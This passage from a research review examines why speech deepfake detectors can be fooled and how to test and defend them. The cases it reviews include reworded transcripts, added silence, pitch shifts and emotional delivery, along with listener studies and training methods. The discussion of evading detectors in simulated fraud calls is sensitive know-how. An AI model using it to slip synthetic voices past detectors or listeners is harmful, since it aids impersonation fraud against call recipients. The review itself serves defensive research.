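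The smaller training set is the obvious possible cause. A detector trained on less than a fifth of the original clips has fewer examples of fake speech, which is itself a form of poor coverage. Losing those clips may have hurt RawNet-2 more because AASIST-2 builds on wav2vec 2.0, a network already trained on large amounts of speech. A good control would be to train both detectors on 4,400 randomly chosen clips with unmatched sentences. Any difference in results between the two small training sets would then be due to the matching.

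The two set-ups may also differ because Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the original detectors to each synthesiser before attacking them, but do not say whether they did the same after retraining. They give no figures for how often the retrained detectors reject real speech. Both the original and retrained detectors caught about 99% of the fakes before the attack, which would be less impressive if they also flagged many real speakers as fake.

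The matching was not perfect either. The training set still contained more fakes than real clips, and the ratio varied from sentence to sentence, so the average perplexity of the two groups differed slightly (128.63 for fakes and 127.13 for real clips). If one sentence has one real reading and two fake ones, and another has one real reading and twelve fake ones, a detector could still learn that the second sentence is usually fake.

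Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a significant vulnerability remains after balancing. This is true of the detectors they retrained, and it is evidence against linguistic bias as the whole explanation. It does not show how much of the *original* detectors' weakness came from wording, because too much else changed as well.

### Sounds and silences

Detectors may also respond to the new vowels and consonants. In *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026) built a detector that shows how much weight it gives to each kind of sound. In one of their tests, the real and fake clips had the same speaker and sentences, so wording could not separate them. Across their three datasets, the most useful sounds were stops such as *t*, fricatives such as *s*, affricates such as *ch*, nasals such as *m*, and the short silences around closures, while vowels mattered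 less.

Their detector is based on a weighted average,

$$P(\text{spoofed})=\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{spoofed}\mid \text{sound } i),$$

where $w_i$ is the share of the clip that consists of sound $i$. This shows how a new word could change a verdict without any change in prosody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that revealing consonants make up 22% of a clip and look 90% likely to be fake, while the remaining sounds look 40% likely. The average is $0.22\times0.9+0.78\times0.4=0.51$. If a new word reduces the share of those consonants to 18%, the average falls to 0.49, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the clip.

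If a detector works like a weighted average, a small change in the mix of sounds could change its verdict only on borderline clips. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulated fraud call, the detector's estimate that a line was human rose from under 1% to at least 58%, which would take a much larger change. Either that detector does not work like a weighted average, or the rewording changed how the whole sentence sounded.

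Which sounds are most revealing also depends on the synthesiser. Nallaguntla, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings*, compared real emotional speech with converted speech of the same transcripts. Like Chhibber and colleagues, they found that fricatives differed strongly from real speech, but they also found strong differences in complex vowels and smaller ones in stops. They tested only two speakers and two conversion systems, so their ranking may not hold more widely. If the most revealing sounds do vary by synthesiser, an attack that works by introducing certain sounds would work on some voices and fail on others, as Nguyen and colleagues' attacks did.

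Chhibber and colleagues also describe an evaluation of 23 speech generators, which reproduced pitch contours very accurately but did worse on nasals and on consonants such as *t*. If synthetic pitch is already close to human pitch, it is a less useful cue for a detector, and changing the intonation is less likely to change the detector's output.

Pauses are a better candidate for a prosodic cause because many detectors are sensitive to silence. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) added four seconds of silence to the beginning or end of finished fakes, leaving the words and their delivery unchanged. The error score of one detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 rose about 65-fold with silence at the beginning and 45-fold with it at the end, though these ratios are large partly because the detector made almost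 no errors to begin with. Another detector, whose training had included clips with the silence trimmed off, was much less affected but started with far more errors. However, the added silence was outside the sentence and far longer than the pause at a comma.

Detectors also differ in how much they rely on silence. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues examined three detectors with similar error rates on ASVspoof 5. They made each detector's internal representation of silent stretches resemble that of silence in real recordings and kept the thresholds fixed.

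| Detector | Fakes accepted before | Fakes accepted after | EER before | EER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.06% | 99.99% | 4.06% | 5.08% |
| SLS | 3.98% | 47.01% | 3.98% | 4.54% |
| CA-MHFA | 5.26% | 5.50% | 5.26% | 5.32% |

AASIST accepted nearly every fake after the change, but its EER barely rose, so the scores of real and fake clips had shifted together and a new threshold would still have separated them. The change hardly affected CA-MHFA, which Staněk and colleagues found relied more on the articulation of individual sounds. An edit that adds a pause might therefore mislead one detector and leave another unaffected.

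Even for AASIST, changing a pause may not count as changing prosody. The researchers found that it often flagged unusually clean silence, so it may respond to the background noise in a pause rather than the pause's length or position. They could not have identified intonation as a main cue, because three annotators labelled the most influential part of each of 100 recordings using a fixed list that had no category for pitch or intonation.

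### Same words, different delivery

*Can Emotion Fool Anti-spoofing?* comes close to testing prosody while keeping the words fixed. Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues (2025) synthesised the same sentences in the same voices with four emotions, then tested RawNet2, trained on ASVspoof 2019, on the resulting speech. The table gives the EER.

| Synthesiser | Neutral | Angry | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
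| StyleTTS2 | 39.00% | 35.17% | 45.00% | 46.75% |
| F5-TTS | 38.08% | 39.42% | 38.42% | 47.25% |
| CosyVoice | 42.17% | 39.75% | 39.58% | 47.50% |

Mahapatra and colleagues emphasise that the detector did worse on emotional speech than on neutral speech overall. Most of the difference came from sadness, which raised the EER by 5 to 9 points for every synthesiser, while anger lowered it for two of the three. The detector's EER was about 40%, not much better than chance. Further training on emotional speech improved the detector, but it still did worse on sad clips, with an EER of 13.67% compared with 5.83% for neutral ones.

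Delivery can therefore affect detection even when the words stay the same. This doesn't show that prosody is responsible, since a sad voice may also be breathier or quieter. The real recordings had the same emotions as the fakes, so the detector may have been worse at recognising sad human speech, at flagging sad synthetic speech, or both.

A different approach is to alter the pitch or speed of a finished recording. In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, Li, Chen and Wei (2025) shifted pitch by up to two semitones (a semitone is the step from one piano key to the next) and changed the speed to between 0.7 and 1.5 times the original. The ten detectors they tested were nearly perfect on the unaltered clips, but most performed much worse after either change, even when the sound quality stayed acceptable.

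Such processing can leave its own traces in the sound, so this may be weaker evidence for prosody than it looks. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) tested two ordinary detectors alongside two watermarking systems, which hide a signal in synthetic audio and look for it later. Changing the speed mainly affected the ordinary detectors, while shifting the pitch impaired all four systems. A watermark does not depend on how natural the intonation sounds, so the pitch shift must have damaged the signal in some other way. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that pitch shifts distort fine details of the spectrum.

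These alterations also differ from the effect of editing a transcript. Raising the whole recording by two semitones keeps the shape of its pitch contour, and slowing it down keeps the pauses between the same words, whereas moving a comma or introducing a new word changes both the contour's shape and where the pauses fall.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary the words and the prosody separately. For each sentence, the experimenters would take an original and a reworded transcript with the same syllable count and stress pattern. They would use a synthesiser like FastSpeech 2, which works from explicit values for duration, pitch and energy, so they could set the prosody directly without processing finished audio. They would then make four clips, pairing each wording with its own prosody and with the other's.

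Let $s_{wp}$ be the detector's score in log-odds of being real, where $w$ is 0 for the old words and 1 for the new, and $p$ is 0 for the old prosody and 1 for the new. The effects of prosody and of words are

$$E_{\text{prosody}}=\tfrac12\big[(s_{01}-s_{00})+(s_{11}-s_{10})\big],\qquad E_{\text{words}}=\tfrac12\big[(s_{10}-s_{00})+(s_{11}-s_{01})\big].$$

These add up exactly to $s_{11}-s_{00}$, the whole change caused by the attack. Suppose the four scores are

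| | Old prosody | New prosody |
|---|---|---|
| Old words | -4.0 | -3.4 |
| New words | -1.2 | 0.2 |

In this invented example, the attack raises the detector's score by 4.2, which moves the clip's estimated chance of being real from 2% to 55%. Prosody accounts for 1.0 of the increase and the words for 3.2. Neither change alone would have got the clip past a threshold of 50%, so a study that reported only verdicts would miss both effects.

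The experimenters would have to measure the prosody of the finished clips, since a synthesiser may not follow its settings exactly. They would also have to repeat the experiment with different voices and detectors.

The effect of words would still combine linguistic bias with the effect of different vowels and consonants. Recordings of people reading both versions aloud could help to separate these. If the detector's scores shift in the same direction for these recordings as for the synthetic clips, the wording is probably responsible. If only the synthetic scores shift, the way the synthesiser produces the new sounds is the more likely cause.

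As of December 2026, no published study appears to vary words and prosody separately in this way. Researchers could run a smaller test without a special synthesiser by giving a detector the garden path sentences from the comma experiments, each synthesised several times with the comma and several times without it. If the scores differ no more between the two versions than between repeated runs of the same version, the pause at a comma is not enough to mislead that detector.

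## What human listeners notice

A fraudulent call that gets past a detector still has to convince the person who answers it. That person may notice that the voice is synthetic, that the caller pauses in an odd place, or that the caller uses words nobody would use on the phone. Listeners can notice any of these without the others, since a human caller can phrase a request strangely and a synthetic voice can read an ordinary sentence.

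Researchers have often tested whether people recognise synthetic speech, but have studied odd delivery and wording much less. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether listeners find anything wrong with clips reworded to fool a detector.

### Telling real speech from synthetic

The largest collection of listeners' reasons for judging a voice human or synthetic comes from an online experiment in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (Warren, Tucker and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,212 people in the United States each listened to 20 clips, decided whether a person or a computer had produced each one, and wrote down anything that affected their decision. This produced 24,240 explanations.

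Accuracy averaged 73%, but the clips came from three collections from around 2021, so this figure applies to the synthesisers of that time. Two newer experiments used more recent synthesisers. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with commercial software from ElevenLabs and asked 300 people to judge single clips. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) analysed an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements on real speech and on fakes from 138 systems.

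| Source of the fakes | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Collections from around 2021 (Warren and colleagues, majority of three listeners) | 62% to 76% | 77% to 97% |
| ElevenLabs clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| 138 systems (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Commercial systems among the 138 | 61.3% | as above |

The overall figure was 71.2%, but results differed widely between types of system. Players recognised 76.8% of the fakes from the family that includes F5-TTS, but only 65.9% of those from systems that generate audio tokens one after another.

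In a 2021 version of the game, players recognised 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at detecting fakes. However, two of the three collections that supplied the real clips appeared after 2021, so the newer recordings may have been harder to judge.

People are much better at telling synthetic speech from human speech when they can compare the two. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played listeners a customer's question over a simulated phone line, then two versions of the reply with the same words, one recorded by an actor and the other generated by one of six current commercial synthesisers. Listeners picked the synthetic voice as the more human one in only 19% of trials. A fraud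 victim, however, has no human version to compare with the voice on the phone.

These figures don't measure whether people catch the fakes that detectors miss. Warren and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained four detectors and compared their average verdicts with the listeners' majority verdicts on 1,700 fakes from one collection. The listeners caught 170 of the 276 fakes that the detectors missed (62%) and 977 of the 1,424 that the detectors caught (69%). Fakes that got past the detectors were therefore only slightly harder for people to recognise.

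That result may not carry over to reworded clips from current synthesisers. Nobody had searched for wordings that would get these fakes past a detector. When listeners caught a fake that the detectors had missed, they mostly said it sounded robotic or had poor sound quality, and newer voices have fewer such flaws.

### Prosody as a clue

Warren and colleagues sorted the explanations into eight categories. The most common was prosody, which covered tone, pitch, cadence and emotion and made up 5,553 of 24,987 labels (22%). They counted pauses and filler words (4%) and speed (2%) separately. Together, the three categories are closer to the usual meaning of prosody and make up 28% of labels. The researchers labelled only the first reason in each explanation, so prosody may have influenced more judgements than they counted.

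When participants cited prosody for a fake clip, they did little better than guessing. They did best on clips where they mentioned hesitations, speed or sound quality. These explanations show what listeners think they are listening for, which may have little to do with how they decided.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested prosody in scam calls. Two human speakers and two synthetic voices read the same four scripts, each in a calm and an urgent tone, and 22 listeners judged all 16 clips. The scripts included filler words, pauses and small repetitions, which listeners often took as signs of a human speaker. The most common label was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

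Bhatti and colleagues report 37.5% accuracy and describe this as worse than guessing, but they counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so 50% is not the right comparison. Their other analysis, which found that participants could barely tell the two kinds of clip apart, is more convincing, though it used only four voices. They also made no version of the scripts without the hesitations, so the experiment does not show how much the hesitations mattered.

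Listeners may sense that something is wrong without concluding that the voice is synthetic. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the parts of 20 clips that sounded artificial, then rated each clip. They marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, against 3.6% of the real speech, yet they rated the synthetic clips clearly lower in quality. The marking rate was low partly because participants could mark a single moment instead of a stretch, and the researchers counted such a mark as about 0.4 seconds of a clip that lasted at least ten. Someone who was certain that the whole clip was fake could therefore be recorded as marking about 4% of it.

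### Wrong stress and misplaced pauses

To find out whether odd delivery bothers people, researchers have to separate it from the sound of a synthetic voice. *Do Prosody and Embodiment Influence the Perceived Naturalness of Conversational Agents' Speech?* (Ehret, Bönsch and colleagues, 2021) did this with human recordings. The researchers wrote four short German phone dialogues and synthesised them with Google's software, which put the main stress on the wrong word or syllable about 2.5 times per dialogue. Two trained speakers then recorded each dialogue twice, once with suitable stress and once imitating the synthesiser.

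The 40 participants rated the human recordings with suitable stress as more natural than the human imitations. The words and the speakers were the same, so the delivery must have caused the difference. Stress may not explain all of it, because the speakers recorded the imitations by talking along with the machine, which could have made them sound stilted in other ways. But the experiment shows that prosody alone can make a human voice sound unnatural.

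Good prosody can also make a speaker more persuasive. In Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues' *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, a voice agent seemed more human when its prosody matched what was important in the sentence, and listeners thought better of the brand it recommended.

The evidence on pauses is less direct. Pouw and colleagues suspected that misplaced pauses lower naturalness ratings, but they had only three systems to compare. Girard and colleagues compared clips with identical words from six systems, each with eight voices. Listeners tended to choose the clip with faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses, whether asked who sounded more human or whom they would rather talk to. Pauses inside a clause, where a misplaced comma would put them, were not reliably associated with listeners' choices. These pauses may have been too rare to measure, and the systems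 also differed in other ways, so the experiment cannot show what effect an added pause would have.

*What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) deliberately varied the delivery. Listeners found fast speech more natural than slow speech, but the shape of the pitch contour made no significant difference on its own.

Listeners do not necessarily trust unnatural speech less. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), people rated voices for trustworthiness before learning that some were AI-generated, and some of the AI-generated voices scored higher than the human ones. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the human voices sound less human. None of these experiments measured whether a misplaced pause makes people trust a caller less.

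### Strange wording

An adversarial transcript is not supposed to make a person suspicious, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this on people. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the new wording is plausible in a real conversation, and call for studies of whether listeners find it unnatural or suspicious.

In place of listeners, they used automatic checks. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the two sentences had to be similar enough according to a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists for the old and new sentences, the similarity is

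$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

and the edit passes if this exceeds a threshold. The score reflects how close the sentences are in meaning. It does not measure whether anyone would say the new sentence. *Could you loan me your writing implement?* means much the same as *Could you lend me your pen?*, but a listener would probably wonder about the person who said it.

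*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reports an experiment in which people read passages before and after a program had replaced some of the words, and rated whether the meaning had survived. The better of two programs scored 3.28 out of 5, below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. That program checks similarity with the same sentence encoder that Nguyen and colleagues adapted for their tests of commercial detectors.

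Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, in which 378 people read reviews altered by nine programs, including all four that Nguyen and colleagues adapted. Readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews. They also judged whether each review was positive or negative, and their answers matched the original label for 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. For the four shared programs, the match rate for altered reviews ranged from 55.4% to 85.9%, so some programs preserved the meaning far better than others.

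The median attack success rate against AASIST-2 was 62.2%. If listeners suspected 60.3% of the successful clips, only roughly 25% of the fakes that the detector had originally caught would get past both the detector and the listener ($0.622\times0.397\approx0.25$).

Real listeners could be more or less suspicious than that. The readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study knew that a computer might have changed the words, and they could reread a sentence as often as they liked. A person on the phone hears it once and, if a word sounds odd, may assume the speaker is nervous or using a foreign language. But a synthesiser may stress an unusual word badly and draw attention to it.

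Strange wording may also lead people to decide that a voice is synthetic. One participant in Warren and colleagues' study objected that "People do not say, on November twenty-two". Some listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study classed a script as AI-generated because they assumed that banks use automated callers. Asking listeners only "human or computer?" would mix such judgements with judgements of the sound.

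### A listening test for reworded speech

A study that fills this gap would need to vary the wording and the speaker separately. Researchers could use six versions of each sentence:

| Version | Transcript | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Synthesiser |
| B | Reworded, and the detector accepts the clip | Synthesiser |
| C | Reworded as heavily, but the detector still catches the clip | Synthesiser |
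| D | Original | Person |
| E | The same words as B | Person |
| F | Original, with a comma in an unnatural place | Synthesiser |

In an invented example, listeners find something strange in 20% of A clips, 45% of B clips, 10% of D clips and 30% of E clips. Rewording adds 25 points when the synthesiser speaks and 20 points when a person does, so about 20 of the 25 points would come from the words and about 5 from the way the synthesiser reads them. Comparing B with C would show whether wordings that fool a detector sound odder than other rewordings, and comparing F with A would show whether listeners notice a change in delivery when the words stay the same.

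Each listener should hear only one version of a sentence, since hearing two would reveal the edit. The clips should follow a short piece of conversation and pass through a simulated phone line, as in Girard and colleagues' experiment. The study should also use several voices from each synthesiser, because Girard and colleagues found that voices within a system differed about three-quarters as much as the systems did.

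Before anyone mentions synthetic speech, listeners would rate how much they trust the caller, and say what the caller wants and whether they would do it. Their description of the request would show whether the rewording had changed its meaning.

The listeners would then listen again, press a key whenever something sounded wrong, and choose whether the problem was in the words, the delivery or the sound of the voice. *Location, Location* (2021) used this kind of marking for synthetic speech, and its listeners seemed able to separate prosody from other faults in quality. For delivery, the researchers could borrow the distinctions used by Bamgbose and colleagues, whose linguists judged pitch, stress and the grouping of words separately.

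Half of the listeners would decide only at the end whether the speaker was a person or a computer, while the other half would decide then whether the wording was strange. Splitting the listeners keeps one question from influencing the answer to the other.

The study would not have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in suspicion from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

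$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2\times0.8+0.3\times0.7)}{(0.3-0.2)^2}\approx 290$$

independent judgements of each version. Girard and colleagues collected 5,868 judgements from 199 people when they compared synthesisers with actors. Divided among six versions and two final questions, that many would give 489 each, which leaves some room for the fact that one person's judgements are not independent. Smaller effects would need more listeners.

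Volunteers who know they are in an experiment probably listen more critically than someone who believes a relative is in trouble. The suspicion rates would therefore be more useful for comparing the six versions than for predicting how many people would fall for a real call.

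## Defences, and how to test a detector for sensitivity to wording

Listeners may catch some reworded fakes, but a bank that screens calls automatically needs a detector that is hard to mislead. Two strategies might help. Some researchers train detectors on prosody, hoping that unnatural pitch or rhythm will reveal a fake whatever the words are. Others train detectors to ignore wording, so that new words alone cannot change the result. Both groups were working on other problems, such as emotional speech and unfamiliar recordings. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published tests of these detectors on transcripts reworded to fool them.

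### A detector that uses only voice measurements

*Pitch Imperfect* (Warren, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that works from six measurements of the voice instead of the audio itself. Software divides a clip into short windows and calculates the measurements for each. Two are the average pitch (F0) and how much it varies. The others are jitter (how much the length of one vocal-fold cycle differs from the next), shimmer (the same for loudness), and the average and variation of the harmonic-to-noise ratio, which compares the regular part of the voice with the noisy part. A small neural network takes the measurements in order and classifies the clip.

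Only the pitch measurements clearly concern prosody. The other four features mostly describe how hoarse or breathy a voice is, and two of them, jitter and shimmer, were among the three that most influenced the detector's verdicts. The results therefore provide little evidence about intonation, stress or pauses.

The detector's EER was 24.7% on the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021, within the range for four older detectors (22.4% to 25.6%). The paper also reports 93% accuracy, but 96% of the test clips were fake, so labelling every clip as fake would have been more accurate. There was no separate test on expressive speech.

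Warren and colleagues argue that their prosody detector resists attack. They used the internal workings of RawNet2 to calculate a faint noise that cut RawNet2's accuracy to 0.7% but barely affected their own detector. However, they designed the noise to fool RawNet2, not the prosody detector. They also point out that their pitch-tracking step gives an attacker no gradient, the mathematical signal that shows how to adjust the audio. A rewording attack does not need a gradient, because the attacker only has to see the detector's scores.

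The paper also acknowledges that the detector may misclassify people who speak in a monotone or have a speech disorder, and that clips of two to five seconds contain little prosody to measure.

### Learning human prosody first

Mahapatra, Ulgen and Sisman (2025), in *HuLA*, started from XLS-R, a large network that had already learned general features of speech from recordings in 128 languages. In the first stage of training it receives only real speech, about 100 hours of English reading. It learns to predict F0 in every 20-millisecond frame, and whether the frame is voiced, meaning that the vocal folds are vibrating. In the second stage it learns to separate real clips from fakes in ASVspoof 2019 while continuing the prosody tasks. The quantity it minimises is

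$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+0.4\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{F_0}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{voicing}}\big),$$

where the three terms are the errors in classification, pitch and voicing. The finished detector no longer predicts pitch, so any benefit must come from what the network learned along the way.

*ProSDD* (Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026) kept the two stages but changed the prosody task. Training hides short stretches of a clip, and the network must pick the correct description of each hidden moment from 101 options. Each description combines a speaker's identity with the pitch, energy and voice activity at one moment. Half of the wrong options pair the right speaker with prosody from a different moment, and the rest pair the right prosody with a different speaker.

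The table gives the EER of both systems, trained on ASVspoof 2019, on three test sets. EmoFake contains emotional fakes made by voice conversion, and EmoSpoof-TTS contains ones made by TTS systems. Both papers call ASVspoof 5 "ASVspoof 2024".

| Detector | ASVspoof 5 | EmoFake | EmoSpoof-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-SLS (same pretrained network, no prosody training) | 25.43% | 8.84% | 18.92% |
| HuLA without the first stage | 23.12% | 5.24% | not tested |
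| HuLA | 17.34% | 3.01% | not tested |
| ProSDD without any prosody training | 28.12% | 14.02% | 10.02% |
| ProSDD without the first stage | 15.55% | 6.37% | 15.02% |
| ProSDD | 16.14% | 3.70% | 9.54% |

Both full systems clearly beat XLSR-SLS, but it is less clear that prosody is the reason. ProSDD did slightly better on ASVspoof 5 without its first stage, and the version with no prosody training came within half a point of the full system on EmoSpoof-TTS. Leaving out the first stage also removes 100 hours of real speech from training, and that speech might help even without pitch labels. Neither paper includes the obvious control of training on the same recordings with a task that does not involve prosody.

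HuLA was also tested on blended emotions, such as surprise mixed with happiness. Its EER was 16.25%, compared with 16.87% for XLSR-SLS. The set had only 160 real clips, so the difference is about one clip.

ProSDD's abstract reports that the EER on ASVspoof 5 fell from 39.62% to 7.38% when the training data also came from ASVspoof 5. Both figures are in the results table, but the 39.62% belongs to XLSR-SLS, not to an earlier version of ProSDD. The best competing detector with the same training data, AASIST, had an EER of 25.77%, so ProSDD's improvement over it is smaller but still large. How much of the improvement is due to prosody is unknown, because the researchers tested ProSDD with parts removed only when training on ASVspoof 2019.

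The same version did much worse on other collections. Its EER was 25.06% on EmoFake and 19.04% on ASVspoof 2019, compared with 3.70% and 0.42%, respectively, for the version trained on ASVspoof 2019. The designers point out that this version had trained only on TTS fakes, while EmoFake contains only voice conversion. ProSDD still did better than guessing on EmoFake, where the other detectors in that comparison had EERs between 49% and 63%.

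*Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, a 2026 review, names explainability as the main advantage of prosody-based detectors. That applies to *Pitch Imperfect*, where an analyst can look up the jitter value behind a verdict, but hardly to HuLA or ProSDD, where prosody is only part of the training and the finished detector gives a single score.

### Training a detector to ignore wording

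Dao and colleagues found that the real and fake clips in ASVspoof 5 differ in wording, and they tried to stop their detector from using that difference. ASVspoof 5 has no transcripts, so they needed another way to specify what the detector should ignore.

The first step was to train a network, called the teacher, to identify which of about 10,300 phrases a person was saying. It was trained on 158,000 English recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The teacher was then frozen, and for any new clip it produces a list of numbers that reflects the wording.

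The detector, called the student, has a shared part that converts audio into features, and two branches that use them. One branch classifies the clip as real or fake. The other is trained to reproduce the teacher's numbers, which it can do only if the features contain information about the wording.

Gradient reversal trains the shared part to make traces of the wording harder for this second branch to find. Normally, training sends an error signal backward through a network, and each part changes in the direction that reduces the error. Here a layer between the phrase branch and the shared part multiplies the signal by a negative number, so the shared part changes in the direction that increases the phrase branch's error. The phrase branch itself still learns to find the traces. The audio passes through this layer unchanged, so the reversal affects only learning.

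The shared part may also discard useful signs of synthesis that are mixed up with the wording. A variational information bottleneck in the phrase branch is meant to limit this. It adds random noise to the branch's internal signal and penalises the branch for passing on too much information. Only the strongest traces of wording should then get through, and the reversed signal should remove only those.

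The whole system minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_s\big(g_s(f(x)),y_s\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_l\big(g_l(\mathrm{GRL}(f(x))),g_t(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VIB}}.$$

Here $x$ is the clip, $y_s$ is its real or fake label, $f$ is the shared part, $g_s$ is the real-or-fake branch, $g_l$ is the phrase branch, $g_t$ is the teacher and $\mathrm{GRL}$ is the reversal layer. The first term is the classification error, the second is the distance between the phrase branch's output and the teacher's, and the third is the bottleneck's penalty. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.1.

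Dao and colleagues trained on ASVspoof 5 and tested on nine other collections of English speech. They calculated the pooled EER across all nine with a single threshold.

| Version | Pooled EER | Average of the nine EERs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline detector | 13.67% | 11.81% |
| Baseline with a bottleneck, no gradient reversal | 11.83% | 8.01% |
| Gradient reversal, no bottleneck | 9.56% | 7.37% |
| Both | 8.72% | 6.27% |

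Gradient reversal made the larger difference, but a bottleneck alone, which doesn't try to hide the wording, cut the pooled EER by nearly two points. Some of the improvement is therefore probably a general benefit of restricting what the network can store. The full system still had an EER of 20.28% on the CodecFake collection.

The new detector also did slightly worse than the top four entries in the ASVspoof 5 challenge on the challenge's test data, with an EER of 5.26% compared with their 3.30% to 4.33%. Those entries did far worse on other data, with EERs between 16% and 27% on ASVspoof 2019, where the new detector's was 4.07%. This pattern would make sense if wording were also a useful clue in the ASVspoof 5 test data and the new detector no longer used it. However, the researchers analysed the wording only in the training data.

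They did not check whether the features still contained information about the wording. A simple test would be to freeze the trained detector, train a new phrase recogniser on its features, and measure its accuracy. Even if the recogniser could not identify the phrases, the detector might still be vulnerable to rewording attacks, because these usually change a few words and the teacher learned only to tell whole phrases apart.

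### Whether the two strategies conflict

Prosody depends on wording, so a detector may need the words to judge the prosody. A pause after *left* is natural in *When Roger left the house was dark* and odd in *When Roger left the house it was dark*. A detector given only the position of the pause could not tell the two cases apart.

Probability makes the problem clearer. Let $w$ be the words of a clip and $p$ its prosody. The evidence that the clip is real splits into two parts:

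$$\log\frac{P(w,p\mid\text{real})}{P(w,p\mid\text{fake})}=\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{real})}{P(w\mid\text{fake})}+\log\frac{P(p\mid w,\text{real})}{P(p\mid w,\text{fake})}.$$

The first term on the right is linguistic bias, which depends only on which sentences occur in each class. The second is legitimate evidence about how a person would say this sentence and how a machine would. A good defence would remove the first and keep the second, but the second also contains $w$. Gradient reversal is meant to remove all information about the words, so it could weaken both.

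HuLA's training goes in the opposite direction because it teaches the network to track voicing, which depends largely on the sounds in the words (*z* is voiced and *s* is not). The network therefore also learns information that nearly identifies the sentence, which is the kind of information the phrase branch looks for. Since both detectors start from XLS-R, researchers could train four versions on the same data (with neither method, with each alone and with both) and compare them on reworded speech.

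The closest existing evidence comes from Nguyen, Fleming and Le's tests of audio language models, in which better perception of prosody did not clearly protect against rewording.

Matched training data, in which each sentence is equally common in both classes, would set the first part of the equation to zero without hiding the words from the detector. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a small scale, and the weakness remained. One possible reason is that an attacker can still look for a sentence that the synthesiser speaks much as a person would, so the second part of the equation gives the detector little evidence.

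### Recordings that pair real and synthetic readings

Several collections now contain real and synthetic readings of the same text. *What Counts as Real?* (2026) describes 2,575 English audiobook recordings matched with fakes from ten TTS systems, in the same words and voice. *PhonemeDF* (2026) matches recordings of read English with the output of four TTS systems and three voice-conversion systems. *HQ-MPSD* (2025) covers eight European languages, with one synthetic version of each recording. Its synthesiser imitated the recording that its output was paired with, so it may have copied some of the reader's delivery along with the voice, which would make the collection less suitable for studying prosody.

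Müller and colleagues' 640 sentences are matched too, but each sentence's fakes came from only one of the eight synthesisers. If the detector missed the fakes of one sentence unusually often, the cause could be the sentence or the synthesiser.

*LJ-Spoof* (Subramani, Ali and Malik, 2026) describes the most flexible collection, with 13,100 recordings of one narrator and about 2.8 million synthetic clips in the same voice. The planned training sets differ in how much text the real and fake clips share, from identical sentences to completely different ones. Training the same detector on each set would show how much matching the text changes its reliance on wording. The collection also varies settings such as random seed and speed while the text stays the same, so researchers could measure how much a verdict changes without any edit to the transcript. The collection is limited to one voice.

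Not every new benchmark uses the same text for real and synthetic speech. In *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing*, Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) used 37 Russian synthesisers to generate sentences from United Nations documents, but took the real speech from ten other Russian collections. A detector trained on this data could do well by recognising diplomatic language.

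None of these collections appears to include several wordings of the same message, which a test of sensitivity to wording would need.

### Putting an upper limit on the miss rate

Most evaluations report how often a detector failed on a particular set of clips. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, instead try to calculate a ceiling on how often it will accept a given synthesiser's output. They synthesise a large number of texts and record $Z$, the detector's probability that each clip is human. The detector makes a mistake when $Z$ is above one half, and for any $t>0$,

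$$P\!\left(Z>\tfrac12\right)\le e^{-t/2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{tZ}\right].$$

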